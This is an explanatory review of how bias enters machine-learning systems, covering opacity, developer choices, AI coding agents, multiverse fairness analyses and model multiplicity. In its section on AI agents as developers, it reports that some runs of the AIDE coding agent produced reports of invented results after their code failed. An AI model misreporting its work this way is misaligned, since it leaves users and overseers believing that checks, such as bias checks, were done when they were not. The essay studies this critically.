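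They propose that strong disparities between groups should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut. A gap of 80 points would oblige it to explain itself even if no one had proved prejudice. They also warn that organisations can use technical complexity as "cover" for refusing to reveal things that people could easily understand, such as what the developers chose to predict. The argument is about organisations' incentives, and how often they act on them is an empirical question. In one early example, at St George's, Evans's manager told him to keep quiet.

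### Opacity as a design choice

A model can also be opaque because it is too complex for anyone to follow. Kroll denies that this excuses its makers. He regards calling a system inscrutable as a category error, because the important questions concern the people who judged the system suitable, not its inner workings. They must have had some reason for that judgement, which others can examine. If they applied a learning method to data without asking what it was supposed to capture, Kroll would call the result malpractice.

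Kroll argues that an investigator can understand a system by studying its design, including its goals and the alternatives its makers rejected, or by measuring its behaviour through its inputs, outputs and consequences. Neither approach requires an explanation of every individual decision. He wants policy to make organisations record their assumptions, their choices and their reasons for considering the system adequate. *Transparency as design publicity* builds on this argument and proposes that organisations should publicly explain and justify a system's design, so that people can judge whether its use is acceptable.

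A record for the postcode model might include the sentence "We assume that past reviewers approved qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups." A colleague could then test this assumption by asking new reviewers to reassess a sample of rejected As and Bs. The record would not correct the labels, but somebody would have to defend a choice that had previously gone unexamined.

Rudin puts the responsibility one step earlier, at the decision to use an opaque model. She rejects the belief that complicated models are necessarily more accurate. She reports that simple models often perform about as well when the data come as a table of meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous offences. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the models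 helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the method did.

Rudin's best-known comparison involves COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A method called CORELS produced a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Judging from its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if it were published.

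She suggests that the law might forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She attributes the popularity of black boxes partly to commercial incentives, since a company cannot easily charge for each use of three rules that fit on a card.

The first rule in the rule list explicitly treats young men differently from young women. A reader can see this immediately and object to it, which supports Rudin's claim that bias is easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model. But even with an interpretable model, somebody still has to decide whether the rule is acceptable.

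Cofone and Strandburg agree that organisations may choose opaque models when transparent ones would do nearly as well. They are more cautious than Rudin about how much performance transparency sacrifices, and describe the trade-offs between performance and explainability as well documented, though often small. The disagreement matters more for free text than for tables of data, because no existing interpretable model can do what a large language model does. An employer could still decide not to rank applicants with a language model, but could not always replace it with equally capable readable rules.

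### When simplicity does the damage

Simple models can also be unfair. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, study models that sort applicants into cells and give everyone in a cell the average score of its members. The postcode model does this with two cells. They assume that a disadvantaged group has fewer members with strong qualifications, and that group membership itself doesn't affect how well anyone would do. They prove that for any simplification that averages together people of different ability, a more complex scoring rule is both more accurate and fairer to the disadvantaged group.

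They illustrate this with a college that stops reading application essays. Disadvantaged students who write excellent essays lose their chance to show it. If students from poorly funded schools write weaker essays on average, the college also has a new reason to count an applicant's background against them, because background now helps predict the quality of the unread essay.

The theorem does not apply directly to the postcode example, because the groups are equally qualified, but extra information can help there too. Suppose the course adds a test that every qualified applicant passes and everyone else fails. A model trained on the same biased approvals would give 0.96 to northerners who pass, 0.64 to southerners who pass and zero to everyone who fails. The old cutoff of 0.40 would accept exactly the qualified half of each group. The 80-point gap would disappear, although nobody had corrected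 the labels or dropped the postcode.

Extra information can also make matters worse. If the developers added group membership instead of the test, As would score 0.50 and Bs 0.30, so every A and no B would pass the cutoff. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a better complex rule exists, but a training procedure that learns from biased labels may not find it. Rudin's position still holds in a narrower form. A model should be readable, but its makers should not achieve this by discarding the information that would let people from a disadvantaged group show their ability.

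Even when the labels are accurate, training can improve accuracy for the majority at the expense of a small group. Suppose 95% of applicants belong to a majority and 5% to a minority, and the developers can choose between two models. The first misclassifies 5% of the majority and 40% of the minority. The second misclassifies 7% and 10%, respectively.

average error of the first model = 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%

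average error of the second model = 0.95 × 7% + 0.05 × 10% = 7.15%

A procedure that minimises average error can favour a small improvement for the majority over a large one for the minority, because the majority counts for more in the average. Methods that keep models simple can add to the problem. Rudin describes a setting in which a rule is added to a model only if it reduces overall error by at least one percentage point. If the minority is 5% of the population, a rule that prevented mistakes about 15% of the minority would reduce overall error by only 0.75 points, so the procedure would leave it out.

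The developers can give mistakes about the minority more weight if they know who belongs to it and think to look, but they may have little incentive to do so. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that an organisation may prefer reducing its total number of errors, which looks good, to reducing the most harmful or inequitable ones.

### Harms that nobody thinks to test for

Opacity is more plausibly a cause of discrimination when nobody can list what a model has learned. The postcode model learned only two numbers, so a developer can check everything it learned by comparing them. The developers of a large language model cannot list what it has learned, so they cannot foresee every harm they ought to test for. They may release a model that discriminates in a way they would have corrected if they had known about it.

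Developers could record every assumption and choice, as Kroll asks, and still not know what their model had learned. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* adopts a distinction between inference opacity, where experts cannot say why an input leads to an output, and training opacity, where they cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters. Learning procedures can be so sensitive to small changes, including the order of the examples, that predicting the finished model from its data is practically impossible.

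Kroll expects some surprises and does not demand that developers foresee every effect. He thinks they can discover unforeseen effects by consulting outside experts, measuring the system in use and revising it. But someone usually has to decide what to measure first.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tried to automate that step. They gave another language model 30 sample applications from each of three tasks (hiring, lending and university admission) and asked it to suggest features that might affect a decision. Their program then created pairs of applications that differed in one suggested feature and submitted them to seven models from 2025. The program flagged a feature if changing it consistently shifted a model's decisions in one direction but the feature rarely appeared as a justification in that model's written reasoning.

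The search found the familiar effects of sex and race, along with some that earlier manual work had not covered, such as Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of an applicant's writing. In hiring, one model accepted applicants with stronger Spanish 4 percentage points more often, and its output usually did not state the reason. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, so the term includes preferences that might be reasonable, such as one for Spanish speakers in some jobs. Five of the seven models also favoured applicants whose names suggested they were black, by 2.7 to 3.7 points. Language models can evidently learn to associate names with race from their training, although Chander had thought a program unlikely to guess race from a name because a programmer would have to teach it to.

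These results only partly support the reply to Kroll and Rudin. The program found the effects from inputs and outputs alone, as Chander recommended. It extended the list of things to test but could not complete it, because it could find only features that the other language model suggested. Some researchers hope to find such patterns by examining a model's internals instead.

The variety of possible harms is easier to see outside hiring. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) took everyday activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, 20 for each group, and make a choice in the same situation. The groups' choices differed significantly in 506 situations, spread over all 17 of the survey's categories. For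 instance, characters described as Native American or Pacific Islander more often reserved a childcare place by texting the provider than through an online form. Across 20 choices between formal and informal channels, these characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, black and Asian characters.

The figure of 506 does not measure how common such differences are, because Alexander and colleagues were searching for them, discarded situations that showed little difference and allowed up to three further attempts at finding one. It does show that these differences occur in places where few auditors would look. Even people who see the results may not recognise a problem. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an alarm on meeting a stranger, one participant objected that the model portrayed women as too fearful, while another found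 the behaviour realistic.

Opacity can therefore help explain why a discriminatory model was released, particularly if its developers searched carefully and missed something obscure. It explains much less when the harm was an obvious one to test for. For example, a company that sells a language model for hiring can repeat Collier's paired audit thousands of times. An unexpected difference in how an assistant books childcare is more likely to be an honest oversight, although the company still chose to let the model make those bookings. Whether that choice makes the company morally or legally responsible is a further question.

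## Experiments and interviews with developers

People who blame a company's workforce for its products rarely know what a different workforce would have built from the same data. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) made that comparison possible by giving about 400 machine-learning engineers the same job. The researchers randomly varied the data, advice and rewards, then measured the bias in the predictions of each engineer's program.

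### The Columbia University experiment

The engineers had to predict people's mathematical ability from biographical details like those on a job application. They trained their programs on data from the OECD's international survey of adult skills, which includes a standardised maths test, and used them to make 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people who were not in the training data. These people had also taken the test, so Cowgill and colleagues could compare the predictions with real scores, which an employer cannot do for applicants it rejected.

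About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. These bootcamp students had an average of 1.2 years of work experience, and 31% had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The other engineers were freelancers from an online platform and had an average of 3.9 years of experience.

A random draw put each engineer in one of four groups:

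- The control group received biased training data.
- The second group received representative data.
- The third group received the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth group received the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting unrepresentative samples.

The biased data contained correct scores for an unrepresentative mix of people. In the trial's registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the researchers call it a "dataset of convenience" that favours people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. Some invented figures show how such a sample misleads a model. Suppose half of all men and half of all women score 310, and everyone else scores 190, so both groups average 250. The sample includes every high-scoring man and every low-scoring woman, but only half of the low-scoring men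 and high-scoring women. The averages in the sample are then:

men = (2 × 310 + 1 × 190) / 3 = 270

women = (1 × 310 + 2 × 190) / 3 = 230

A model that learns this sample perfectly will rate women 40 points below men. An engineer could correct this by counting each low-scoring man and high-scoring woman twice, but would first have to work out who was missing from the sample.

The rewards also varied at random. Students faced a lower or a higher accuracy threshold for passing the assignment, and could earn one of two levels of extra credit for beating it. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. These rewards all depended on accuracy for a representative population, so the engineers stood to gain from correcting the bias in their data.

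Cowgill and colleagues also had the programs evaluate candidates who were identical except for gender. This paired audit detects a program that uses gender as an input. Only the comparison with real test scores could reveal a program that does not use gender but underrates women through a proxy such as occupation.

### Data and effort

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. But a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers, who worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards when their data were good. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour's work improves a program more when the data are better, so engineers have more reason to do it. The engineers' effect on the outcome came from effort and incentives and did not require prejudice. *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* (Klein, 2020) reports from a talk by Cowgill that both the data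 and the programmers affected the outcome.

The effect of the data depended on how badly the researchers had skewed the sample, and their four-page summary gives no figure for the data's share of the bias. The researchers also gave the engineers the data. At a company, somebody would have chosen that dataset for convenience, perhaps without asking who was missing from it. That counts as biased data in the experiment, but it would also be an unexamined choice by a developer.

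### The engineers' demographics and implicit bias

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on an Implicit Association Test wrote less biased code. The test, which in this experiment concerned gender and careers, uses how quickly people pair words and pictures as a sign of unconscious bias.

These results count against the idea that programmers' prejudices pass straight into their code, at least for a task like this one. The evidence is weaker for black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5% of the sample, or roughly 20 people across all four conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference for them. The implicit-bias result depends on how well the test measures prejudice, and *Reproducibility of Implicit Association Test (IAT)* (2023) treats the link between reaction speed and unconscious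 bias as an assertion. If the test measures prejudice poorly, more prejudiced engineers could have written more biased code without the comparison showing it.

VentureBeat first reported that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected its headline and story because it had misinterpreted the paper. In the paper, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors. Two men's errors, for example, were more likely to be correlated. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions therefore improved accuracy, although neither was less biased alone.

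The reason is statistical. If two programs have errors with the same variance *v* and a correlation of *r*, then:

variance of the averaged error = *v* × (1 + *r*) / 2

Averaging halves the variance when there is no correlation, but reduces it by only 20% when the correlation is 0.6. It cannot remove an error that both programs share, so if each underrates women by ten points, the average will too. A mixed pair may therefore be more accurate without being any fairer to women.

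The main argument for diverse teams is that somebody will notice a problem that others overlook. Cowgill and colleagues combined finished predictions from people who had worked separately, so they did not test whether a colleague would have noticed a problem or persuaded anyone to fix it.

### Reminders and technical advice

Reminding engineers about bias made their programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance. The usual measure of error separates the two effects:

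mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose that programs underrate women by ten points on average and that their errors have a variance of 225. The mean squared error is 10² + 225 = 325. If a reminder makes engineers more careful and cuts the variance to 100, the mean squared error falls to 200, but the programs still underrate women by ten points on average.

Engineers who understood the technical paper's advice reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Understanding was not assigned at random, so those who understood the paper may have been better engineers to begin with. The result for the whole group is more useful to an employer, and it suggests that circulating good advice will achieve little unless somebody checks that people can apply it.

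The experiment provides its strongest evidence on how engineers respond to a flaw in their data when someone else has defined the task. All the engineers had to predict the same test score, so they could not introduce bias by choosing what to predict, which is one of the main ways developers can do so. Many of them were inexperienced, and experienced teams might handle flawed data better. The experiment also measured only bias in predictions, not the effects of an employer setting a cutoff or a manager overruling a score.

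### How teams settle what to predict

At work, developers often have to define the outcome themselves. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe six months of fieldwork in 2017 at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected details of people with poor or limited credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

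The staff first agreed that a good lead was a person whom a particular dealer would finance. They planned to learn this from dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared their records, so they turned to credit scores. The law barred CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. The company had approximate ranges for only about a tenth of its leads, and the suppliers of those ranges divided the scale differently. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chance of a loan, so the question became whether a person's score was above 500.

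Many people fell between 476 and 525, and the best model could place them on the correct side of the cutoff only slightly more often than chance. The data scientist tried adding tax and income data for each postcode. Such data can act as a proxy for race, but he dropped them because they did not improve the model. The team decided against buying commercial credit data, and the company halted the project two months later.

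The two definitions would have treated people differently. A model that learned from dealers' decisions would have repeated any prejudice in them, although most people would still have had a chance of being financed by some dealer. A model that selected people with scores above 500 would have excluded everyone below that line, including people whom dealers had financed in the past, but it might also have led dealers to consider customers they had passed over. Passi and Barocas do not regard either definition as obviously fairer.

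The staff never explicitly debated this. Passi and Barocas conclude that the available data, costs and business requirements shaped the project much more than the practitioners' values did. Testing everyone at CarCorp for prejudice would therefore have revealed little about whom the product was going to exclude. The project never produced a working model, so its effects on borrowers are hypothetical, but Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company.

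More recent interviews had similar results. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked 15 data scientists in education and healthcare how they had chosen what to predict. The interviewees wanted a valid label, meaning one that captured what they cared about. They also wanted one they could predict accurately, explain easily, afford to collect and use in other places.

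The developers interviewed compromised on validity more readily than on accuracy. One would proceed with a project only if the model's AUC reached 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. There is no comparable number for validity. Another interviewee, who was predicting complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease had proved hard to predict. This interviewee was demonstrating a new method and would have worried more about the switch if doctors had been going to use the model.

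A third interviewee wanted to measure students' "academic work ethic". The model predicted grades from standardised test scores and rated students' work ethic as poor if their grades fell below the prediction. The ratings had some support, since students with low ratings were more willing to copy homework, and the ratings matched later retention and graduation. But a student who works night shifts or cares for a relative may also get lower grades than their test scores suggest, and may leave college for the same reason. If poorer students do more paid work, the model could classify them as lazy even though its developer had no prejudice against them.

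Developers sometimes catch such problems. One built a model to identify patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. The developer then realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. No workaround seemed feasible, so the developer abandoned the project. Guerdan and colleagues attribute the discovery to a personal interest in biostatistics. The developer's background mattered in this case, but comparing developers by race or sex would not capture it.

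Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a minimum standard for validity as well as accuracy before they start. This would make it harder to lower the standard gradually as problems arise. Their interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks and spoke mostly about validity, so the study cannot show how often these compromises lead to discrimination.

### The tools that developers have for finding bias

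For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues conducted 35 interviews and surveyed 267 practitioners in what they describe as the first systematic investigation of what commercial teams need to build fairer systems. They found that the solutions in the research literature only partly matched the problems teams faced.

Guerdan and colleagues note that in 2025 most available toolkits still helped developers only after they had chosen what to predict. For instance, a toolkit could calculate the equalised odds difference for the work-ethic model, but it could not determine whether disappointing grades are a sign of laziness.

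The eleven practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) wanted teams to review ethics and bias early in the design process. They also recommended self-examination, work across disciplines and formal oversight. An early review could have led CarCorp's staff to discuss the question they never discussed, though the practitioners' support for such reviews does not show that they work.

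### AI agents as developers

A developer can now describe a task in ordinary language and have an AI system write the code that trains a model for it. Researchers have begun to test these code-writing systems much as Cowgill and colleagues tested engineers.

In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write programs for tasks such as predicting creditworthiness, employee performance and reoffending. The instructions listed the available inputs and let the model choose which to use. On average, the programs used a given sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or age, about 88% of the time. The models were selective about inputs. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, included 89.1% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of deliberately useless ones, such as a person's favourite colour.

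When Bui and colleagues asked for explicit if-then rules instead, sensitive attributes appeared only about 59% of the time. The models recognised sensitive attributes equally well in both kinds of code, so failing to recognise them does not explain the difference. Telling the models in general terms to avoid bias did not help. Explicitly forbidding sensitive attributes and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the attributes less common, but they still appeared more often in the machine-learning programs than in the rules.

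The models may have kept sensitive attributes because they learned from published code whose authors kept any column that might improve accuracy. Bui and colleagues did not test the cause or give the same tasks to human programmers, who might have kept just as many. Including race does not always make a trained model's output discriminatory, so the study measures a risk that arises in the choice of inputs, before training.

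*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) examines the models that two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, built to identify skin cancer in photographs. The agents received four versions of the instructions. The first did not mention fairness, and the second added "Be fair towards skin tone." The third asked for a minimal difference in AUC between light and dark skin, and the fourth also suggested methods for achieving it. Each agent ran seven times with each version.

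None of the programs that AIDE wrote under the first two versions used the skin-tone column. Under the third, three of the seven included steps meant to improve fairness, and under the fourth, all seven did. MLZero responded to the simple request for fairness by adjusting the balance between cancerous and harmless cases, which had nothing to do with skin tone.

Even the detailed instructions did not make the results fairer. The agents often gave more weight to images from underrepresented skin tones, but their programs still performed close to chance on the darkest skin. Programs written by human experts were more accurate and fairer. For the fairest of these, the experts removed duplicate and poor-quality images and chose the version of the model that best balanced overall accuracy against the gap between skin tones.

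The Columbia engineers mostly failed to follow technical advice, whereas AIDE followed it every time but without success. The comparison is loose because the tasks and data differed. Richter and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they used OpenAI models from 2025 that newer ones have since surpassed. They also found that some AIDE runs ended with reports of invented results after the code failed to run, and they had to repair the software to complete the experiment. A user who relied on such a report could wrongly believe that the model had been checked for bias.

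When a coding agent selects race as an input and a developer accepts the code without reading it, the result is explained by both the agent's learned behaviour and the developer's unexamined choice. The developer could have prevented it by reading the list of inputs, which takes much less skill than explaining why the agent chose them.

An agent's design can also make a difference. In *FairAgent*, Dai and Zhang (2025) built a system that checks the data for potential biases and applies corrections according to the user's requirements, and they report significant improvements in performance. When developers build this check into an agent, users do not have to think to ask for it.

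## Experiments that vary design choices while the data stay fixed

Developers who have a dataset and something to predict still make many smaller choices, and they usually see the result of only one combination. Some researchers have therefore kept the data and the label the same and built a system in hundreds or thousands of plausible ways, to measure how much these choices affect the gap between groups.

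### How a multiverse analysis works

Psychologists developed multiverse analysis after many published findings failed to replicate. Researchers who study the same data can reach different conclusions depending on choices such as which participants to exclude. If they run the analysis in every reasonable way, they can see whether a finding depends on one of these choices.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted the method to test the fairness of machine-learning systems. It has six steps:

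1. List the choices involved in building the system, with the plausible options for each.
2. Combine the options in every possible way. Three choices with two, three and four options would give 24 combinations, or "universes".
3. Build the system for each universe and record its performance and the gap between groups.
4. See how widely the gap varies.
5. Calculate how much of the variation each choice accounts for, alone and together with others.
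6. Examine the most important choices in detail.

The first step, listing every design choice, is hard because developers make some choices without examining them. They weigh up some, such as the type of model, but make others out of habit, such as taking the logarithm of income. They may not recognise some as choices at all, such as moving a cutoff later because of an outside constraint. Once these are listed, somebody has to consider them.

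### Predicting health coverage in 61,440 ways

Simson and colleagues used US census data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. Race was the protected attribute. They varied nine choices:

| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Whether to leave out race, sex, both or neither as inputs | 4 |
| Which racial groups, if any, to drop from the training data | 5 |
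| Whether to rescale numerical inputs | 2 |
| How to group ages | 4 |
| How to group incomes | 4 |
| How to turn ordered categories into numbers | 2 |
| Which type of model to train | 4 |
| How to split the data into training and test sets | 4 |
| Where to set the cutoff | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 systems. Their equalised odds differences covered the whole possible range, from 0 to 1.

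Performance gave little indication of fairness. The F1 score, which rises as a system finds more of the people with coverage and falls as it raises more false alarms, had a correlation of only 0.149 with the equalised odds difference, so a linear relationship with F1 accounts for about 2% of the variation in that gap. Most of the systems had similar F1 scores but very different gaps, so a developer who checked only performance would have missed the differences. A useless system can also have a gap of 0, for example if it predicts that nobody has coverage.

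Simson and colleagues divided up the variation using functional analysis of variance. This method measures how much the average gap changes when one choice changes and all the others vary freely, and then how much more of the variation depends on particular combinations of choices. The way of splitting the data accounted for 37.5% of the variance, its combination with the cutoff for 31.3%, and the cutoff alone for 8.1%. No other choice or combination accounted for more than 0.8%.

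The effect of the cutoff depended heavily on how the data were split into training and test sets. With a cutoff that classified only the lowest-scoring 10% of people as lacking coverage, the average gap was 0.99 if the split preserved the proportion of people with coverage in both sets, but between 0.21 and 0.25 with the other three ways of splitting.

Leaving out race or sex, the remedy that many people would try first, was among the ten largest effects only in combination with other choices. The most important choice was one that developers tend to treat as routine. Simson and colleagues found this surprising, and the size of the groups may explain it.

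### How much of the spread comes from tiny groups

With more than two groups, the equalised odds difference is the largest gap between any two of them. The census data had nine racial categories. The smallest contained about 0.01% of the people in the training data, and the two smallest together contained 0.33%.

In a test set of 20,000 people, a group of that smallest size would have two members. Suppose one of them has health coverage, and a system correctly identifies 97% of covered people in every other group. If the system also identifies this person, the group's true positive rate is 100% and the gap is 0.03. If it misses them, the rate is 0% and the gap is 0.97. A single prediction could therefore determine whether the system looks fair.

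The split determines which people are in the test set, so it can change the score in this way without changing how the system would treat anyone else. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five other random seeds and found a similar spread and similar importance for each choice, so the result was not specific to one draw. Tiny groups could still have affected it, because each new draw also selects a new handful of people to represent them.

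In their second study, they ran a more direct test by keeping all 61,440 models and their predictions fixed and changing only the evaluation. They could compare all racial groups separately or compare white people with everyone else, include or exclude the groups that a model's developers had dropped from training, and use all the test data or one of six subsets. These options gave 28 ways to evaluate each model. The highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9 for 94.51% of the models and covered the full range from 0 to 1 for 5.80%.

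Simson and colleagues give detailed scores for two of the models. One, with a typical amount of variation, scored 0.64 on the full test data when they compared all the groups separately. Leaving out the two smallest groups reduced the score to 0.33, so about half of the gap came from groups that made up 0.33% of the training data. Comparing white people with everyone else reduced it to 0.02. The other model, chosen for its high variation, fell from 1.00 to 0.03 when they combined the minority groups.

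The pooled figures are not necessarily closer to the truth. If a system fails most Alaska Natives, their results will barely affect an average that also includes every black and Asian person in the data. Simson and colleagues warn that developers could exploit this by choosing the most flattering evaluation, which they call "fairness hacking". For a tiny group, a high score alone cannot show whether the system seriously mistreats the group or made one unlucky prediction.

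The range from 0 to 1 is therefore poor evidence that ordinary design choices can determine whether a system treats large groups fairly or terribly. The variance shares have the same weakness, because the first study compared all nine groups separately throughout. They show only which choices affected this score. The remaining gap of 0.33 in the typical model is large, but other small groups may have contributed to it.

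Simson and colleagues do not claim that the same choices will matter elsewhere, and they advise against simply adopting the combination with the best score. They also show that the method need not take much computation, since a random 1% of the systems, about 614, was enough to identify the most important choices.

### Unemployment predictions in Germany

Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, applied the method to German social-security records. They predicted at the start of a period of unemployment whether it would last at least a year. An employment office could use such predictions to decide who needs help. They built 900 pipelines by varying the type of model, the amount and years of training data, the inputs, the rescaling of numbers and whether the training data included non-Germans.

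Their systems could give two answers when one was too uncertain. Conformal prediction, the method they used, gives each possible answer a score:

score = 1 − predicted probability of that answer

It then uses past cases to find a threshold that the correct answer's score stays within about 90% of the time, and keeps every answer whose score is within that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If a model gives someone an 80% chance of long-term unemployment, that answer scores 0.2 and the alternative scores 0.8, so only long-term unemployment remains. If the chance is 60%, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so both answers remain and an official might review the case.

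The 90% target applies to everyone together, so it can hide differences between groups. Across the 900 pipelines, the median share of people whose correct answer was included was 91.17% overall and 91.14% for non-Germans, but it was 92.7% for non-German men and 88.6% for non-German women. At 88.6%, 114 in every 1,000 non-German women would receive a single, wrong answer, compared with 100 at the target rate.

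Coverage of non-German women depended mostly on whether the numbers were scaled and which type of model was used. Leaving the numbers unscaled raised coverage by 2.8 percentage points. Compared with ordinary logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the related elastic net method raised it by 1.6 points, while random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, lowered it by 1.9 and 2.0 points. Dropping non-Germans from the training data changed it by only 0.1 points.

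The tree-based methods also gave a single answer more often, which would leave officials with fewer uncertain cases to review. A developer with no prejudice against non-German women could choose one for that reason and still expose them to more confident mistakes. This is better evidence of a harmful unexamined choice than the extreme scores in the US study, though the effects are only a few points. Broden and colleagues examined one application and did not measure what officials would do with the predictions. Rescaling had barely mattered in the US study, so developers cannot assume that a choice will be harmless because it was harmless in an earlier project.

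### Equally accurate models that treat people differently

Developers often have several models that perform equally well but make different mistakes, a situation called model multiplicity. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition, which for one measure of performance and one of fairness amounts to:

|performance(A) − performance(B)| ≤ ε and |gap(A) − gap(B)| > ε′

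Here ε is the largest performance difference people are willing to ignore, and ε′ is the smallest fairness difference they care about.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 in each group would do it well. Model A rejects 20 of the suitable women and makes no other mistakes. Model B rejects 10 suitable women and 10 suitable men and makes no other mistakes. Both models are 90% accurate, with 180 of the 200 applicants classified correctly, but A selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, while B selects 40% of each.

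*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that less discriminatory alternatives almost always exist, because developers can usually distribute a given number of errors in many ways. The more errors a model makes, the more room there is to redistribute them. This challenges the common assumption that a company must sacrifice accuracy to reduce discrimination.

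If the groups differ in the outcome, there is a limit to how accurate a model with equal selection rates can be. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would do well. A perfect model would select 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Equalising those rates would require at least 20 mistakes, such as rejecting ten suitable men and accepting ten unsuitable women, so the model could be at most 90% accurate. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove a general version of this result in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*. In the example, any model that is at most 90% accurate has an alternative that is at least as accurate and selects men and women at equal rates. But the proof allows someone to choose the decisions with full knowledge of the outcomes, and developers may be unable to train such a model from the information on an application form.

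Multiplicity also affects individuals. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes medical models with similar average performance that gave conflicting predictions for the same patient. Higher-capacity models conflicted less when the extra capacity also improved accuracy.

Models can also make the same decisions in different ways. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recounts a credit-scoring study in which two models made identical predictions for everyone, although gender influenced one model, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

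### Changing only the random seed

Developers can produce different models without consciously changing anything. Training usually involves random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. A new seed can change a neural network's initial weights and the order in which it processes the training examples.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated these two effects. They trained a small neural network 50 times to predict people's income from census data, using the same training and test sets each time. They averaged the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates, and this average varied widely from run to run while overall performance stayed fairly stable. The average is less sensitive to one extreme gap than the equalised odds difference, and because it compared only two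 groups, tiny racial categories cannot explain the result.

Almost all of the variation came from the order of the examples. When the researchers kept the order and changed the initial weights, the gaps in different runs rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 when they kept the weights and changed the order.

A neural network adjusts its weights after each small batch of examples, so the last few batches can strongly influence the finished model. Women with high incomes were the smallest group in the data, and the share of them whose predictions changed during the later stages of training was almost twice as high as in any other group. Ganesh and colleagues then rearranged the examples for one final pass through the data. Ending with a balanced mix of high- and low-earning women reduced the gap between groups about as much as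 some established methods for reducing bias. A different final order widened the gap while preserving overall accuracy.

In an ordinary training run, nobody chooses the order of the examples, and the resulting gap is learned behaviour that no developer intended. But the developer decides whether to train once and accept the result. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gap varied about as much between passes in a single run as between separate runs. A developer could therefore save the model after each pass and compare the gaps with little extra computation.

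### Looking for a fairer model

Developers already try many versions of a model to improve its accuracy. Black and colleagues argue that developers should also compare the gaps between groups and choose the least discriminatory of the models that perform equally well. Whether or not the law should require this, the possibility of such a search changes what people can reasonably blame developers for. A developer who had no prejudice and could not explain the model's internal workings might still have found a less discriminatory one by retraining.

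Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million models on lending, employment and income data, randomly varying the training records. The selection-rate gap often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. They estimate that each model cost about $0.00004 to train.

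Sceptics object that such a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be fairer. Hays and colleagues answer with a rule for stopping. Developers estimate the cost of training another model and the value they place on reducing the gap, and stop when the expected improvement is no longer worth the cost:

expected improvement = chance that the next model is better × average improvement if it is

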